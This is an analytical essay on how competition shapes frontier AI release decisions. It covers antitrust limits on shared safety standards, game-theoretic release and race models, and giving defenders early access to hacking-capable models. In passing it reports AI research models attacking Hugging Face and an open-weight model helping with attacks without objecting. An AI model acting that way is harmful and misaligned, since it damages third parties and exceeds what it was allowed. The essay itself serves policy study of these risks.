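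A good safety reason does not by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers could reply that they were adopting a safety standard and would still compete on everything else, and courts often weigh the benefits of such standards against their effects on competition. But courts usually look for benefits to customers, and a common limit would make customers wait longer for a better model. Most of its benefit would go to people who might otherwise suffer in a disaster.

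A company takes less legal risk if it sets and publishes its own limit. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan this way, with each developer adopting the common limits individually. However, a developer that acts alone still risks falling behind unless its rivals credibly promise to stop as well. The more firmly developers promise this to one another, the more their separate decisions look like an agreement.

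Altman linked the discussion of perplexity to the White House Accords, in which developers had agreed to establish safety standards. The administration's support may make a federal lawsuit less likely, but the accords do not change the Sherman Act, under which states and private customers can also sue. Felstead argues that even the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage useful cooperation. Anthropic asked in 2024 for official guidance on what developers may agree to, and Felstead suggests either such guidance or new legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing.

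A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of this difficulty, because no company would need a promise from its rivals. Amodei wants such a law, whereas Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed between companies. Under either arrangement, developers below the limit could keep improving until they reached it. The leading companies would then have to compete for customers on price, speed and reliability until someone showed it was safe to go further.

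## What game theory says about releasing early

Developers want common limits because each may have good reason to release early even when all would do better by waiting. Game theory studies decisions like this, where each side's best choice depends on what the others do.

### A game with two developers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two developers have each finished a dangerous model. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release it now or hold it until the safeguards are better. A developer that releases alone earns 10 from sales. If both release, they split the market and earn 4 each. If both hold, they earn 5 each from their older models. A developer that holds while the other releases loses its customers and earns 0. Each developer that releases early also loses an expected 2 from harms such as lawsuits and lost trust after an attack.

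If the rival holds, releasing brings 10 − 2 = 8 and holding brings 5. If the rival releases, releasing brings 4 − 2 = 2 and holding brings 0. Releasing is better in both cases, so both developers release and get 2 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had held. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold does not solve it unless somebody can enforce it, because each developer would gain 3 by breaking the promise while the other held.

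Now suppose a developer that holds can sell the model to selected customers, which adds 4 to its payoff whatever the rival does. Holding then brings 9 if the rival holds and 4 if the rival releases. This is more than releasing would bring in either case, so both developers do better by holding, even though neither has become more cautious.

However, the customers left off the list may buy elsewhere instead of waiting. If enough of them do, the gain from restricted sales could shrink from 4 to 1, making release the better reply again.

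| Gain from restricted sales | If the rival holds | If the rival releases | Better reply |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold 5, release 8 | Hold 0, release 2 | Release |
| 4 | Hold 9, release 8 | Hold 4, release 2 | Hold |
| 1 | Hold 6, release 8 | Hold 1, release 2 | Release |

Restricted sales must add more than 3 for holding to be the better choice whatever the rival does. If they add between 2 and 3, each developer is better off doing the opposite of its rival, so one sells to everyone and the other sells only to customers on its list. Spring 2026 looked a little like this, with GPT-5.5 on general sale and Mythos Preview restricted, though Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about whether their safeguards were good enough.

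The result depends as much on the cost of 2 as on the sales. That cost covers only what the releaser expects to lose, and most of the damage from a hacking model would fall on other people. If the law made developers pay for enough of that damage to raise their expected cost above 5, holding the model back would be the better choice even without restricted sales.

Releasing can also do less added harm when a rival releases, because attackers can then use the rival's model anyway. Suppose that this harm falls from 2 to 0 if both developers release, and that restricted sales add 3.5 to the payoff from holding. If the rival holds, a developer gets 8.5 from holding and 8 from releasing. If the rival releases, it gets 3.5 from holding and 4 from releasing. Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does. Two developers that trust each other will both hold, but a rumour of a launch could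 make both release. An outside evaluator who could confirm that the rival was holding would help a great deal here, but would change nothing in the original game, where each developer wants to release even when it is certain that the other will hold.

### An early model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early formal model of developers who neglect safety to get ahead. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures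 the enmity between teams.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, then each of *n* teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They take more precautions when ability matters more to the outcome than cutting corners does. The table applies the model's formulas to an example in which μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

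| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Most people would expect the result on the number of teams. The result on information is more surprising, because the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how far along their rivals are. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team without that knowledge has no particular reason to think the race is close.

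Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's ability than if they know only their own.

The assumption that the race has one winner fits the evidence from 2026 least well. Anthropic and OpenAI both stayed in business after launching competing models on the same day, and Moonshot's third-ranked model attracted more subscribers than the company could serve. A developer that launches second loses some sales but can launch first next time, so it has less reason to take safety risks than a team in the game-theory model does. The assumption would fit better if one developer's AI began improving itself so quickly that no other developer could catch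 up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also assume a finishing line, which is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and existential risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Each firm is then in much the same position as the developers who release and get a payoff of 2 when they could have had 5.

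### When developers can watch and respond

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its precautions once. Real developers launch an AI model every few weeks and can react to each other, which changes the results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as that gap widens.

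The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by changing its plan. The firms can instead pace themselves, with the leader stopping a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe and waiting for either safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. Neither firm needs a law or a contract to do this, because each is protecting its own future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, the two firms could end up either racing or pacing themselves.

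*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simpler game, where two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe developer has less than about a 52% chance of losing its whole payoff, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. This risk to the developer itself must exceed about 92% before the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between these thresholds, either outcome can be an equilibrium. The exact thresholds depend on the game's payoffs.

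Fudenberg and Koh's model also fits the evidence least well here, because it assumes that a disaster ends both firms' profits. When OpenAI's research models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suffered embarrassment and extra work, but it still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. If criminals used a model like Mythos to rob banks, most of the losses would fall on the banks and their customers. A developer that fears losing control of its own AI may slow down out of self-interest, but self-interest gives much weaker protection against misuse by customers. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

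Their result on information is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to abandon a slower pace. A leader in a one-time race cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind. In a continuing contest, a firm that speeds up must expect its rival to notice and do the same, which removes much of the benefit. The leading developers are closer to a continuing contest, since they compete repeatedly and each uses internal models well ahead of anything it sells. That supports letting outside evaluators report on those internal models.

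### Giving the model to defenders first

In all these models, a team that builds a powerful AI also deploys it. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, separates the two steps in a game with three players: a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory has finished a new model and moves first. It can commit to a number of weeks during which only the defender can use the model, release it to both sides immediately, or withhold it from both for the whole game. Until the defender's head start ends, the attacker has to work with the previous generation.

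The defender and the attacker then compete for 48 weeks over one to three software flaws, and each side can take one action a week. The attacker needs two steps, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and can then do damage every week. The defender needs four steps (finding, patching, testing and shipping), and users then take about nine weeks to install the patch. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to discover the flaw it repairs, then attack users who have not installed it. Better models raise each side's chance of succeeding at an action.

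An action that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. The table adds up these waits for a single flaw, using the success rates in *The Oracle's Gambit* for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and allowing one week to ship the patch.

| Laboratory's choice | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | Who is first on average |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Withhold Mythos Preview, so both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
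| Release Mythos Preview to both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Give Mythos Preview only to the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

The gap between the attacker's model and the defender's matters more than how capable a shared model is, because a better model for both lets the attacker start doing damage earlier. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. Keeping the attacker one generation behind lowered the frequency to 0.26 and cut the defender's losses by more than a quarter.

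The success rates behind these figures are estimates from GPT-5.1, and nobody has measured the actual rates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They gave each simulated expert the same benchmark results and system cards and had it estimate how often each model would succeed at each action in a week. The game uses the average of the five estimates. Because one model played all five roles, the estimates probably share many of the same mistakes, so any agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

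To allow for this uncertainty, Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next. Giving the defender early access was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials, and most often for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The conclusion therefore does not depend on the exact success rates, though every trial kept the same rules and three players.

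Early access is the laboratory's best choice when it prevents more damage than the laboratory loses by delaying release. The best head start is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement and shorter when the laboratory loses more from each week of waiting. Landolt and colleagues measured losses in units of one week's damage from an unpatched flaw, and assumed that the laboratory loses 0.05 for each week of delay. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which improved the defender's position by 3.48 while the laboratory lost 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. If the laboratory lost more than about 0.145 a week, a 24-week head start would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

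The recommended head start depends heavily on the number of flaws assumed. The best length fell from 24 weeks to 12 when there was one flaw instead of two, and Anthropic's partners faced thousands. Landolt and colleagues warn against treating the result as a precise duration.

The laboratory in this game also gives the defender's losses the same weight as its own costs. A company that gave them only a fifth of that weight would value the 24-week head start at about 0.7, less than its cost of 1.2, and would release the model sooner. Income from restricted sales would reduce the cost of each week of waiting and so favor a later release, but the game does not include it.

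### Attackers with other suppliers

The assumption in *The Oracle's Gambit* that fits the evidence least well is that attackers stay a generation behind until the laboratory lets them catch up. The paper models only one laboratory and leaves competition between laboratories to future work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a British government evaluation published on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that evaluation, a second developer's model, evidently GPT-5.5, scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

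Other tests show a larger gap. Mosk cites scores from ExploitBench, which measures how well models write exploits: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks but far behind the leading US models, and that it helped with attacks without objecting.

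An attacker who needed a model without safeguards was therefore months behind, roughly the head start that *The Oracle's Gambit* recommends. But an attacker who could get past OpenAI's safeguards had a fairly close substitute within weeks.

Commey allows for attackers who find another supplier. The chance that defenders are ready before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

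μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. (This μ is unrelated to the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.) Commey assumes that defenders need 4.8 months on average, which makes μ 2.5 per year. A 24-week head start gives these results.

| Average time attackers need to find a substitute | Chance that defenders are ready first |
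|---|---:|
| 1.05 years (Commey's assumption) | 58% |
| 3 months | 37% |
| 1 month | 17% |

In the last row, even an unlimited head start would leave the chance at 17%. Once attackers can easily go elsewhere, waiting longer does almost nothing for defenders. A developer would do more for them by helping them install their protection faster.

Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Giving defenders early access and then publishing the model's files was best for society in 31% of them, and publishing immediately with safeguards was best in 44%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which combinations Commey chose to include. They do not contradict the 80% to 95% in *The Oracle's Gambit*, where the laboratory cannot publish a model's files with safeguards. But they show that the case for early access becomes less clear when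 attackers have other suppliers and the developer has more choices.

Commey also points out that commercial pressure can favour too much restriction. A developer earns money from controlled access even if the control protects no one, and it does not bear the losses from attacks that excluded defenders could have prevented. In the invented game, restricted sales worth more than 5 would make both developers hold back their models even if releasing them did no harm.

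### How fast laboratories develop

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of development but not the decision to release. A laboratory in this model cannot finish a system and then withhold it from customers, so the results apply more directly to the proposals for common limits than to a case like Mythos Preview.

Gan follows several laboratories through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. It chooses one share for capability research and keeps that share throughout the period. Its expected payoff is

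e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first term is the chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, where *H* is the total danger built up across the industry. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's payoff. The second term reduces the value of later success, where *T* is the laboratory's arrival date and *r* is the discount rate. In the last term, Π is the commercial prize for the leader, *p* is the laboratory's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the laboratory is worth without it. A head start raises *p*. In Gan's baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

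The first of Gan's three propositions is that competing laboratories develop faster than they would under a common rule, which sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces *H* by at least 0.0025, but a racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least 0.083, or 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.083, and another 0.005 arises because each of three laboratories counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize. The proposition holds only if slowing down reduces risk more at high research shares than at low ones, which is true in the baseline but not for every choice of numbers.

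The second proposition is that adding laboratories makes each one less willing to wait. With two laboratories in the baseline, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research. The share rises to 50% with three laboratories and to 95%, the most the model allows, with four.

The third proposition is about an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. The laboratories would then slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead and each would take into account the full danger of research that advances everyone. This result doesn't justify publishing the files of an AI model that can hack, since Gan's model includes neither attackers nor foreign rivals. Even a short delay in publishing would also bring back part of the race.

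### Where Gan's percentages come from

Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with three companies, a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed, and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then adjusted the importance of a head start until competing laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The 75% risk from racing is therefore an input to the model, and the other percentages follow from it and the other chosen parameters.

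| Share of computing power that every laboratory must spend on safety | Risk of catastrophe when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the model, making every laboratory spend five times as much on safety lowers the risk from racing by about 21 percentage points. The reduction would be larger if the laboratories did not respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it could reduce the risk without slowing the race.

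A rule shared by all three laboratories reduces the risk much more, but mainly by almost stopping capability research. With 5% of computing power spent on safety, the best shared rule allows 0.06% for capability research and lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%. If only one laboratory cut its research share to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%.

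The figures depend heavily on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, coordination lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, laboratories would not choose the 50% share that Gan assumed, whatever the value of the head start. Gan's conclusion that competition speeds up development is more reliable than any of the percentages.

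Of the assumptions in Gan's model, leaving customer revenue out of the payoffs fits the evidence least well. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so it could sell any computing power it moved out of research, and it would lose less by slowing down than a laboratory in the model does. But its customers move quickly to new models, and a slower laboratory would have fewer new models to sell. Including revenue could therefore make the race slower or faster, depending on how quickly customers leave a developer whose best public model is getting old.
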